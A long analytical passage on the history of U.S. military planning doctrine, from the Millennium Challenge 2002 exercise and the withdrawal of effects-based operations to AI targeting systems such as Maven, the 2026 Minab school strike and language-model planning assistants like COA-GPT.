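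The net assessment gave Bell's staff no warning of the attack, although the evidence existed. Van Riper's *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), written as the exercise ended, quotes an American assessment of 15 July. Analysts had noticed aircraft practising to arrive over a valuable ship at the same moment as missiles from the surface, and had interpreted this as training. Major General Dean Cash, who directed the command's experiments and knew both sides' plans, watched the staff miss the attack. He said the net assessment was supposed to "see all, know all", and "obviously, it failed". Bell himself had sensed the attack coming, which Cash attributed to experience and constant talk among commanders.

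### Restarting the exercise

The umpires returned most of the fleet to the exercise. Kernan gave the reasons a month later at a press briefing, recorded in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). The real ships in the exercise had to keep to approved training lanes near the coast, and the simulation had moved the virtual fleet to match them, although the Navy would normally have fought from beyond the horizon. Controllers had also switched off the ships' simulated self-defence systems, which had been attacking airliners and merchant ships. Real troops were waiting to land, and their transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours.

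These are fair reasons for continuing, and the first two cast doubt on the count of 19 sunken ships. But a retired naval officer with 30 years' experience in surface warfare had assessed the damage for the exercise. When controllers found that a flaw had stopped American missiles from shooting down missiles launched by aircraft, the officer removed every hit by an air-launched missile, which saved only one ship, a cruiser. The umpires counted four ships as destroyed, none of them a major warship. By Van Riper's account, they chose that number to leave enough ships to continue the exercise. The U.S. Naval Institute (2002) recalled that umpires cancelled the sinking of several carriers in a Japanese war game before the Battle of Midway, which Japan lost.

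Events after the restart did more damage to the test. From 29 July the exercise director gave orders directly to Van Riper's chief of staff. Controllers told the opposing force to switch on its air-defence radars so American aircraft could find and destroy them. They forbade it to use chemical weapons, and later had its troops surrender two of four disputed islands because the Americans could not muster enough force to take all four. American sensors could not find Van Riper's character in the simulation, so controllers scripted the character's whereabouts each day until a scheduled raid killed him. Van Riper had stopped acting as commander six days into the exercise.

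Controllers also created a false success for the database. Bell praised a planned special forces raid as proof that Operational Net Assessment worked. According to Van Riper's report, the information for the raid had come from the control group, and staff later "reverse-engineered" the operation to connect it with the database.

The exercise included a real example of the second link in the invented chain. Controllers assumed that if the Americans destroyed certain communications nodes, the enemy would switch to mobile and satellite phones, which the Americans could intercept. Van Riper's forces used couriers instead, and signal lights to launch aircraft. The database already recorded that he commanded this way, but the planners went on as if he did not, so more information would not have helped them.

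Kernan said that Van Riper had judged an experiment as if it were an exercise, and denied that anyone had fixed the result in advance. Cash added that the opposing force was there to put pressure on Bell's staff, while a separate red team was assigned to attack the concepts themselves. An experiment may need such constraints, but a constrained experiment cannot show that the concept beats an enemy who is free to respond. Zenko found that the command's own final report admitted that controllers had constrained the opposing force until "the end state was scripted".

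Kernan acknowledged that effects-based operations "ain't ready yet" and that the tools for net assessment did not yet exist. Yet by the command's own account, it sent the Joint Staff a proposal to adopt net assessment that same month. The proposal relied on survey answers in which participants called the database useful, and the Pentagon's requirements council endorsed it in December 2003. Van Riper's criticisms reached the press in 2002, but his report remained secret until 2024, after an eleven-year review involving five agencies, according to the National Security Archive (2024).

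### Israel's war in Lebanon

Critics soon had an example from a real war. In July 2006 Israel attacked Hezbollah, an armed Lebanese movement, using a new doctrine that drew on effects-based ideas. The Israelis relied at first on air power, and after 34 days of fighting Hezbollah was still firing rockets into Israel. The Winograd Commission, Israel's official inquiry, blamed the prime minister, the defence minister and the military chief of staff for going to war without a proper plan. It also found serious failings in the army's readiness and in the ground operation.

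General James Mattis, a Marine who took over Joint Forces Command in November 2007, argued that effects-based operations were one of the main causes of Israel's poor performance in the 2006 Lebanon war. His *USJFCOM Commander's Guidance for Effects-based Operations* cited an Israeli general who thought the doctrine contradicted the basic principles of running an army. Some Israeli officers had come to believe that precise air attacks on critical systems could paralyse an enemy with little or no need for ground forces. Others could not understand the terminology, so commanders interpreted the same orders differently. Mattis thought the army had meanwhile neglected planning and the training of infantry, tanks and artillery to fight together.

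Most of these details come from one study by Matt Matthews, published by the US Army's Combined Arms Center. The center's doctrine writers had already concluded in 2007 that effects-based operations had no place in Army doctrine, so the study is not neutral evidence. Effects-based doctrine could well explain the confused orders, and it probably encouraged the early reliance on bombing. But the belief that air power can win wars is much older than effects-based operations, and no targeting concept required ministers to go to war without a plan. Mattis himself wrote that the Israeli army had performed poorly for several reasons.

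### The Mattis memorandum

On 14 August 2008 Mattis told his staff, in a two-page memorandum with five pages of guidance, that Joint Forces Command would no longer "use, sponsor, or export" the terms and concepts of effects-based operations, Operational Net Assessment or the systems analysis behind them.

His main objection was that an enemy has free will. Courage, imagination and resolve make it impossible to predict how people will react to an attack, he wrote, and more technology would not change that. The doctrine's promise of predictability had given American headquarters what he called a "counterproductive information appetite". Officials had drawn almost the opposite lesson from Millennium Challenge. Nextgov's *Assessing the challenge* (2002) reports that they concluded effects-based operations required even more data about the enemy.

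Mattis also thought the method shifted decisions from commanders to their staffs and drew authority up to headquarters. He wanted commanders to state their intent clearly and let subordinates work out how to achieve it. He admitted that the military had "fast-tracked" some concepts before history, experiments or current operations had proved them.

He wrote that effects-based thinking did work against "closed systems" such as power grids, roads and railways, where planners could measure the results. It had also led officers to assess more than physical damage. He kept the analysis of nodes for choosing targets, the study of an enemy's society and politics, and regular assessments of progress. In the invented chain, he accepted the first link but would not plan on the last.

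### The airpower reply

Air Force writers answered that Mattis had blamed the concept for faults that Joint Forces Command had introduced. They said the command had added net assessment and its software to the concept over the Air Force's objections. Deptula complained that the command's staff had turned a way of thinking into a checklist of dozens of steps. Air Force colonels P. Mason Carpenter and William Andrews wrote that the command had burdened a useful concept with "an unworkable software approach to war". Armed Forces Journal's *Maligned and misunderstood* (2009) made the same case, arguing that the original principles had never required perfect intelligence. Even Van Riper, who applauded the ban, agreed that Deptula and Warden were right to make targeting officers think about systems, and said that the command's version had done the most harm.

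The reply is fair about the database, since most of the faults on Mattis's list, such as the jargon, the excessive engineering and the excessive demand for information, belong to the procedure Joint Forces Command built. But his point about free will applies to any plan that depends on an enemy giving up, with or without software. Airmen answered it by citing wars they thought effects-based planning had helped to win. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Improvisation Won't Do It* cites Iraq in 1991, Kosovo in 1999 and the opening of the war in Afghanistan in 2001. Mattis counted the first two as evidence for his own side, because he thought bombing without ground manoeuvre had been inconclusive in both.

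Both sides could cite the same wars because the effects-based approach, once separated from the database, predicts very little. Air Force doctrine writers later called it "a way of thinking" that requires no particular strategy and even allows for wearing the enemy down. This version avoids Mattis's objections, but no battle could prove it wrong.

Both sides also had institutional interests. Some Army officers suspected that the doctrine was a way to move money from ground forces to the Air Force, and some airmen suspected that the ban was meant to exclude the strategic use of airpower. Mattis had made up his mind against the doctrine by 2005. After an e-mail by Van Riper attacking it spread through the services that year, Mattis replied that he disagreed with nothing in it.

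### Why this doctrine could be withdrawn

Joint Forces Command dropped effects-based operations with a memorandum. By contrast, American planners left fire out of their nuclear damage calculations for about five decades, and the KGB ended Project RYAN only weeks before the Soviet Union collapsed.

Evidence alone does not explain the difference. The command saw its net assessment fail in 2002 and still went on to promote it. It withdrew the doctrine only after getting a new commander, who had powerful allies in the Army and the Marine Corps, which wanted the doctrine gone. The omission of fire had no such opponents after 1961.

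Effects-based operations were also new and not well established. Mattis had no authority to rewrite the doctrine shared by all the services, but he did not need it because, as the Joint Staff observed, most of the concept had never entered joint doctrine. Unlike the nuclear damage tables, the concept had no arsenal or war plan depending on it.

The assumptions behind effects-based operations were also easy to see, because Joint Forces Command had published its method, with definitions and diagrams, and critics could quote its claims and dispute them. By contrast, few people outside the targeting staffs knew that the vulnerability numbers used in nuclear targeting left out fire damage. The forecasts of effects-based operations could also be tested quickly, because the wars in Lebanon and Iraq showed within months whether an enemy had given up.

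The ban did not cover NATO's similar "effects-based approach to operations", which Mattis considered different. The Air Force kept the idea and by 2013 was gathering its scattered passages on the subject into a single manual. Joint Forces Command closed in 2011.

### Measuring progress in Iraq and Afghanistan

The doctrine's measures remained in use after its name was dropped. According to CNA, staffs in both wars first assessed progress with the effects-based framework of performance and effectiveness measures. They repeatedly ran into the problem that had defeated analysts in Vietnam, which was that the numbers left out local conditions. New commanders often overhauled the assessment process they inherited.

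Measures of performance can look good while an operation is doing harm. Bithorn (2014), in *The Haunting Rhymes of America's Wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan*, describes how two NATO helicopters mistook a Pakistani border post for an enemy position in September 2010 and killed three soldiers. Pakistan closed a vital supply crossing for ten days, and insurgents destroyed about 150 trucks. A count of successful strikes would at first have included this one, because the crews believed they had hit an enemy position.

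Measures of effectiveness worked little better. From 2009 to 2012 the NATO-led force in Afghanistan emphasised the number of attacks that insurgents started. Bithorn, drawing on a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, argues that the force chose this figure because it showed the most favourable trend. The figure was a poor measure of a political contest in which the Taliban could wait for foreign troops to leave. A district may have few attacks because the government controls it or because the insurgents do.

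Bithorn wanted a replacement modelled on the hamlet scores from Vietnam, with regular data on local security, public services and people's attitudes to the government. Commanders would set a "tilt line", the lowest level of public support at which the campaign could still succeed, and change their approach if support fell below it. This would measure something closer to the purpose of the war than a count of attacks. But commanders would have to decide where to set the line, and the Army's counterinsurgency manual gave no method for collecting such data or judging its relevance.

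The military also kept analyzing enemies as networks of nodes and links. In May 2011, shortly before it closed, Joint Forces Command issued the *Commander's Handbook for Attack the Network*, a guide to finding the weak points of enemy networks. The U.S. Army War College's *AY23 Campaign Planning Handbook* still has an appendix on the six systems into which the old database divided an enemy, and another on assessing operations. In *Precision Warfare*, Gage and Jonas (2025) describe network analysis as an established part of doctrine. Their algorithms find the shortest path between two nodes and identify groups that may share an identity, and they propose combining the results with polling to assess operations.

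## AI systems that find and rank targets

The enemy database that Joint Forces Command promoted in 2002 could take a year to build and needed software that did not yet exist. By early 2026 every American combatant command, a headquarters that runs operations in a region or field, had a licence for the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. The software gathers satellite pictures, drone video, radar tracks and intelligence reports in one place and suggests what to strike. It supported the US attack on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Officials praise its speed and the small staff it needs, but they have published far less about how many civilians the strikes kill or whether the strikes help to win a war.

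### From drone video to a fire order

Project Maven began in April 2017, when the Pentagon approved Marine colonel Drew Cukor's plan to search drone footage with software. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, describes the demonstration that won over Cukor's superiors, in which a white dot appeared on the screen whenever a particular object came into view. Google worked on the project until employee protests led it not to renew the contract. Palantir's platform for displaying the video and detections then grew into the Maven Smart System.

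Suppose a drone films a rocket launcher parked under trees. A computer-vision model trained on many labelled pictures draws a box around the launcher and scores how well it matches the label. Someone has to choose the score above which the software shows a detection. A lower threshold finds more launchers but raises more false alarms.

The software then combines the detection with other evidence. If a radio signal came from the same trees last night, an analyst can see it beside the video instead of searching another system. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, called the result a "common operating picture", according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

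Maven can also suggest the launcher as a target and help staff rank it against others. It picks out the friendly unit in the best position to strike and proposes a direction of attack and a munition. If an officer approves the strike, Maven sends the target's details and the order to fire straight to the artillery's own computers, so nobody has to retype them.

Fixed sites usually reach the target list more slowly. Analysts choose these "deliberate" targets in advance, and Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, maintains a list that has grown over decades. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that AI mostly helps the military identify unknown or moving targets, and helps less with sites already on such a list.

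The role of language models is less clear. Maven includes Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic. Albergotti says that Claude scans and summarises documents. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command also used it to identify targets and simulate battles. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) argues against seeing Claude as the main source of targets in Iran. It also calls "AI targeting system" a poor description of Maven, because how the military organises its staff around the software matters as much as what the software can do.

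### Israel's reported systems

Israel used AI to produce targets on a large scale in the war in Gaza that began in October 2023. *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), by Airwars, a British group that records civilian casualties, summarises reports about two systems. The Gospel used machine learning to produce potential targets so quickly that Israeli officers compared it to a "mass assassination factory". Lavender at one stage identified 37,000 people as potential targets because of apparent links to Hamas, the Palestinian group Israel was fighting. One Israeli intelligence source described spending about 20 seconds on each target and adding nothing except "a stamp of approval". At 20 seconds each, one person could have approved all 37,000 in about 26 eight-hour days.

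The Israeli military rejects this description. In a statement to The Guardian in April 2024, it said that it did not use AI to identify militants or predict who was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people its forces could attack. It also said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently and check that it met the definitions in international law. In November 2023, the military had promoted the Gospel as a way to produce targets quickly, in which software made a recommendation and a human analyst compared it with their own identification.

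Much of the disagreement is about how officers used the software. The military described what its directives required, and the intelligence sources described what they did under pressure to approve targets quickly, so both accounts could be accurate. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado also had the authority to reject the computer's classification. The sources are anonymous, and the military has not published records showing how long analysts spent on each target. According to Airwars, Israel has never officially acknowledged killing civilians in strikes for which AI identified the targets.

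### Counting staff and targets

*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study for the research centre CSET, reports that 20 people in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps did targeting work in 2022 that had taken 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Officials cite this comparison more often than any other figure for Maven. The corps's first test of Maven, in August 2020, had gone poorly.

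The saving in labour is probably large, but the comparison is rough. In 2022 the corps was passing the locations of possible Russian targets to Ukraine, usually with Maven's help. Kraus reports that it sent 70 on some days and 267 on its busiest. Ukrainian forces decided whether to fire and then fired, so they may have done some of the work that the American staff had to do in 2003. The figure of 20 people also probably excludes the engineers who build and maintain the software, and it doesn't measure how good the targets are.

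The other prominent figure comes from Iran. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, reports that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. But The Decoder writes that Maven, with Claude inside it, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Software can suggest targets that are never struck, and neither number shows how many suggestions people rejected.

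Dividing 1,000 by 24 gives about 42 targets an hour, but this does not measure how quickly anyone reviewed them, because staff had prepared many of the targets well before the war. One team checking all 1,000 during the first day would have had 86 seconds for each. Ten teams sharing the work over the previous two days would have had nearly half an hour for each. The public evidence does not show which example is closer to the truth.

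After the first day, American forces slowed to about 400 targets a day, and they had hit 5,500 by 11 March (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The newspaper also gave an Israeli count of more than 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets, and reported that both militaries were using Maven.

Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the agency that runs much of Project Maven, gave a still higher figure. Airwars quotes his claim that Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, "choosing and dismissing targets on the battlefield". This figure describes capacity, much like the measures of performance in effects-based operations, and officials have offered no measure of effectiveness to go with it.

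### Civilian harm and strategic effect

Armed forces can count strikes within hours, but commanders who rely on official figures learn of civilian deaths late, if at all. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports the number of strikes that US Africa Command had announced by the end of November 2026. The command stopped sharing its casualty estimates and civilian harm assessments in 2025. *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (Airwars, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the Pentagon accepted that two attacks in Yemen the year before had killed more than 140 civilians.

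The military also has trouble finding out which strikes involved AI. In February 2024 an American strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, had said that computer vision helped find targets for the more than 85 strikes that night. When Airwars and The Independent asked about al-Rawi's death, a spokesperson first answered that there was no indication of AI in the targeting process, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those Moore had described. Airwars has read hundreds of the military's civilian harm assessments and found none that examined the technology used to select the target.

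According to Erfan's summary of the Bloomberg investigation, the Pentagon cut its offices for reducing civilian harm by about 90 per cent under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Central Command's team went from ten people to one. Maven did not require these cuts, which were a political choice. But they left the military with fewer people to check for civilians near targets while it was gaining the means to strike more of them.

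The effect of a strike on the wider war is hard to put into a database. In British practice, a legal adviser says whether the military could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser says whether it should. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, argues that no fixed rule can answer the policy adviser's question. A lawful strike can anger a country whose support a peace settlement needs, divide a coalition, or end the cooperation of local people who supply intelligence. Software can compare the distance to a target, the fuel and the available munitions because it has data on all of them. It has much less data for predicting how people in a district will feel next year, a limitation shared by the hamlet grades that guided American bombing in Vietnam.

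Faster targeting also uses up ammunition faster. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that artillery units will run out quickly unless the Army speeds up resupply, and they propose extending Maven to do it. This is a sensible way to keep artillery supplied, but it would also make a high rate of fire easier to sustain, whether or not that rate serves the purpose of the war.

### Whether AI makes strikes more precise

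People who built or sell these systems argue that the technology protects civilians. A Palantir spokesperson called it critical to protecting civilians in war. Kraus quotes a member of the Maven team who said "the machine can't be worse than a human". Another blamed resistance at Google for the American drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, arguing that better software would have detected the civilians. Maven played no part in that strike, so this claim is a guess about what the software would have done.

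The published figures on detection do not support so much confidence. According to Pentagon data made public in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's figure fell below 30 per cent. These figures are old, and current models may do much better.

A single accuracy figure can mislead because the share of alerts that are false depends on where the software is used. A detector might, for example, flag 90 per cent of military trucks and wrongly flag 5 per cent of civilian ones.

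| Place (invented) | Military trucks | Civilian trucks | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road near the front line | 100 | 50 | 90 | 2.5 | 97% |
| Market district with a few insurgents | 10 | 490 | 9 | 24.5 | 27% |

The software is the same in both rows, but an officer who learned to trust it near a front line would be wrong to trust it as much in the market district. Patriot crews made this mistake when they carried their confidence from the missile attacks of 1991 into a war with few missiles and many friendly aircraft.

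A strike can also go wrong after a correct detection. During one raid in Maven's early years, an algorithm noticed a person hiding in bushes that the human screeners had all missed. During the 2019 raid in Syria on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed near the village of Barisha, and the ground commander called in an attack. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) recounts what a man named Barakat told the American broadcaster NPR. He was on his way home from work at an olive press when the attack blew off his right arm and killed the two friends travelling with him. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and has never released the results of a second review. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but people had to judge in the middle of a raid whether its passengers were enemies.

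Shabibi's article, which Airwars and the news site The Intercept published together in November 2026, is the main attempt to test the claim of precision against events. Maven reached Somalia in December 2017, in one of its first uses in war. Airwars had records of alleged American strikes there going back to 2007, so it could compare the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures. The last row of the table follows from the first two.

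| Somalia | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The increase in strikes accounts for most of the rise in civilian deaths. At the earlier average toll per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which explains about 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 or so reflect a higher average toll per strike. The Intercept notes that more strikes are consistent with Maven's aims, which included finding more targets. Software that made each strike somewhat safer could still increase total deaths if it made strikes much more frequent.

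The comparison cannot show that Maven caused any of this. The Intercept (2019) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which lifted a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not hurt civilians. The administration also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes. Looser rules would explain both more strikes and more harm without any software. The last nine months of the "before" period also came after the change, so the comparison does not cleanly separate the two.

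The date Maven arrived is also a poor guide to when troops used it. Kraus reports that special operations troops in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it. They later found that it sometimes helped, though more than half its detections were wrong. An analysis that treats December 2017 as the start of Maven's use therefore includes some strikes made while the software was switched off.

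The numbers are also small. The published fractions correspond to about 9 of the 64 earlier strikes and about 32 of the 153 later ones. If the true rate of harm had not changed, a gap that large would still occur by chance roughly one time in four.

Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The Somali figures support this, but the looser rules could have hidden a real improvement. Settling the question would require a list of which strikes used AI, which Shabibi (2026) writes remains classified, in the version of *Maven's dawn* on Airwars' site. Dell and Querubin could study the hamlet grades in Vietnam because the equivalent records had survived. The war with Iran may be even harder to study. Hudson writes in an opinion article that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes there, which would leave hardly any strikes without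 it for comparison.

### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the attack to the United States. It counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, and found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts of the dead range from 155 to more than 175. The mission said the weapons were two cruise missiles, and press reports identify them as Tomahawks, which neither Iran nor Israel has.

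The Associated Press (2026) found that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit, yet more than 120 days later the Trump administration had not directly accepted blame. In July CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* (2026) reported that commanders had not ordered the intelligence review that normally follows such a mistake. By late October the Pentagon had not published its findings. Most of what is known about the causes therefore comes from unnamed officials speaking to journalists.

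Their accounts agree that old data played a central part. The school stood on land that had once been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound, and American records still listed the site as military. Walls and separate entrances had apparently cut it off from the compound by 2017, and a satellite picture from 2018 showed painted walls and a football pitch. In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them, but in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. The record stayed there for nearly seven years, unseen by the people choosing targets. The military label went uncorrected in much the same way as the figures for Vietnamese guerrillas that analysts in Saigon copied from month to month.

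Sources disagree about what AI contributed. In March, Albergotti's sources blamed the people who built the target lists and said a machine would probably have avoided the error. They said software could have compared old and new satellite images or found the school through an internet search. Reviewers normally check targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike and can request a computer comparison of images if something seems odd. Nobody has said publicly whether reviewers requested one at Minab.

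Bloomberg's September investigation, as summarised by EconoTimes and Erfan, attributed a larger role to the software. Officials involved in the Pentagon's review said that Maven had included the site among those it recommended for the first day. Some Central Command staff had relied on it too heavily, and some expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent information, which it did not do. No civilian-harm specialist had assessed the site. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered the attack. Erfan's headline, that the Pentagon blamed AI, goes further than the findings, since investigators also pointed to the old intelligence and the staff cuts.

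These accounts are consistent if people created the wrong record and Maven passed it on. The site might have been struck without Maven, because it was already recorded as a military facility and a staff working by hand could have chosen it from the same list. To show that the software changed the outcome, investigators would need evidence that it moved the site up the list, or that reviewers checked the site less carefully because Maven had recommended it. Officials have alleged over-reliance in general, but no public document shows it in the handling of this target.

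The best evidence of a fault involving the software is that some of the people using Maven thought it was checking for deficiencies in the intelligence. Palantir said that it was "not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was to blame. After the strike, Palantir added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that reviewers missed. As with Patriot's developers and crews, each side expected the other to make a check that did not happen.

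### The military's case

The older methods were slow and also led to mistakes. American planners organise air attacks in a 72-hour cycle whose timelines date from the Vietnam War. One of the CSET researchers saw General Tommy Franks, who commanded the 2003 invasion of Iraq, repeatedly get frustrated at waiting three or four days to hit targets that had suddenly become urgent. In recent years, staff have compiled much of the target list in spreadsheets and slides, which different headquarters struggle to keep consistent. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco argue that these inconsistencies can lead to civilian deaths or attacks on friendly forces. NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and American forces attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, both before Project Maven began.

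The Minab strike supports part of this argument. The CSET study found that the main obstacle to wider use of these systems was access to data that individual units keep in their own files. A system with access to the analyst's 2019 note might have prevented the strike.

Speed can make targeting more or less careful, depending on what staff do with the time they save. Suppose 2 per cent of the sites on a list are wrongly labelled as military. A staff that reviews 100 sites slowly and catches 90 per cent of the errors would expect 0.2 wrongful strikes, while a staff that rushes through 1,000 sites and catches half would expect 10. If the second staff used the software's help to check more thoroughly and caught 95 per cent, it would expect one, which is more than the slow staff but half as many per site. Officials have not said how much of the time saved goes into checking.

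Commanders also stress that a person approves every strike. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, wrote on 11 March 2026. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision at Minab. That is probably true, and it shows that approval guarantees little when the person approving sees the same mistaken record as the software. One officer described to Manson how he or she agreed with the algorithm in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed Project Maven, has warned of "short-circuiting critical human review". In September witnesses told Congress that human approval might not be enough to keep control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics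 warn*).

Besides being approved, strikes must comply with targeting rules much older than Maven. Military lawyers scrutinise Central Command's list, staff estimate the harm to people nearby, and the law of war protects schools unless the enemy is using them for military purposes. Former officials told Albergotti that Central Command would have removed the site from its list if anyone had identified it as a school. The rules were adequate for that case, but lawyers could apply them only to the information on record.

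The Pentagon has continued to expand its use of Maven. In 2026 the deputy defense secretary told Pentagon leaders that it would become a "program of record", a status meant to secure its funding and spread it across the armed forces. According to Hudson, the decision came while the military was still investigating the strike on the school.

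## Language models that draft plans and analysis

Many headquarters officers spend their days reading reports and drafting plans rather than choosing targets, and armed forces have begun to use language models for this work. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text of its own, such as a summary or an order in the usual format. Much of its training text about war is doctrine, so some critics fear that a staff asking for advice will get its own doctrine back. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 support parts of that argument, but they also reveal faults that don't follow from it.

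### What a staff asks a model to do

When a staff receives an order, it first works out what the order requires and what information is missing, a step American doctrine calls mission analysis. It then drafts several courses of action, compares them, often in a war game, and recommends one to the commander. A language model can help at every step. An officer gives it the order, intelligence reports and relevant manuals, then asks for a summary, three draft plans or a list of each plan's risks. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (Johansson and Riihonen, 2025) concluded that the ability to summarise and generate text directly suits many military tasks.

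The Pentagon is paying for such tools. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists eight American programmes, including Thunderforge, which companies led by Scale AI began building in March 2025 for the commands in Europe and the Indo-Pacific. Thunderforge is meant to draft operation plans and orders, then test them in automated war games. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) notes that secrecy makes it hard to judge how well such systems work, though research prototypes are easier to examine.

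### Inside COA-GPT

In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) described a planning assistant they built at the US Army Research Laboratory around GPT-4, a model far behind today's. They tested it in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II, where a friendly force of 16 units, mostly tanks, had to cross a river, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective on the far side.

The model first received a prompt, which contained standing instructions to act as a commander's assistant and excerpts from doctrine on six forms of manoeuvre, such as envelopment and flank attack, and on the main offensive and defensive tasks. The user then added the objective, a description of the river and its four bridges, and the position of every unit. Within seconds the model produced several named plans with sketch maps. The user chose one, asked for changes in ordinary English and approved the result.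 The game then played out the approved plan several times.

Doctrine and other assumptions entered partly through the prompt, which contained excerpts that anyone can read and dispute. The objective in the prompt also included an instruction to cross "via multiple bridges", which ruled out a single concentrated crossing before planning began.

The software's rules contained other assumptions. The model could order a unit to move to a point and fight whatever it met, or to attack a particular enemy unit, but it could not order a unit to hold fire or wait until another was in place. The score added 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and subtracted 10 for each friendly unit lost. If the same number of units crossed, a plan that destroyed 12 enemy units and lost 9 would score the same as one that destroyed 4 and lost 1, though the first would lose more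 than half the force. The excerpts covered retrograde operations (organised movements away from the enemy), but the score subtracted 10 points for every unit that went back over a bridge.

The third way was through GPT-4's training, which took place before the researchers wrote their prompt. The training data for such models probably includes many published manuals, and nobody can trace a given piece of advice to the sentence that produced it.

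Goecks and Waytowich report that the system produced sound plans faster than an expert human or programs that had learned the game by trial and error. But the enemy in the test moved to fixed defensive positions and fired when units came within range, so the plans never faced an opponent who adapted, as Van Riper did in 2002. The human feedback also consisted of the same two prewritten instructions each time.

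*Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025), an Italian Army major's study of COA-GPT, warns against repeating McNamara's reliance on the body count. It cites a finding that only 2 per cent of American commanders in Vietnam thought the count an effective measure, which suggests that a score can shape a war even when few of its users believe in it. Kills are a reasonable measure for some missions, however. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a US Army prototype that finds plans by trial and error, without a language model, and rewards them for enemies killed. Its mission was "attack to destroy", so the count was close to the purpose, but it would be a poor guide to a mission meant to protect a town.

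Two other designs incorporate doctrine more deeply. Park and colleagues propose training a model on the enemy's doctrine so that it can guess where undetected units are, for example by inferring that artillery is behind high ground. Their map would show observed units in solid lines and guessed ones in dashed lines, which would be a useful warning as long as commanders remember the difference.

*Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)* (Imanov, Yilmaz and Kulali, 2026) describes a model for which doctrine made up about a quarter of the training text. The training formula turns each output and the main principles of doctrine into lists of numbers, measures the distance between them, and adds 0.15 times that distance as a penalty. The penalty grows as a plan departs from doctrine, whether or not the plan would work. The reported results are implausible, partly because the paper describes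 training a very large model on the same small body of text about a thousand times. But the formula shows how easily a designer could make agreement with doctrine a goal of training.

### How advice could harden doctrine

Suppose a manual recommends crossing rivers at several points at once. A model that has read the manual drafts three plans, all with several crossings. The staff readily accept one because it matches their training, whereas an officer who wanted a single crossing would have to argue for it. The exercise goes well enough, and the report records a successful crossing at several points. That report joins the documents that the next model reads, where it looks like independent evidence for the manual, even though nobody has tried a single crossing.

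In *Algorithmic Doctrinal Reinforcement*, V. Srivatsan (2026), a retired Indian Navy commander, describes a five-stage loop. Planners build assumptions into a system, such as the assumption that the enemy will act rationally, and developers train it on historical data that reflects the same assumptions. The system then gives unusual scenarios low confidence scores, and those scenarios end up in annexes. Commanders short of time accept whatever fits doctrine, because they only have to justify departures from it. Finally, software that ranks its outputs by confidence and relevance keeps the unusual scenarios away from decision-makers.

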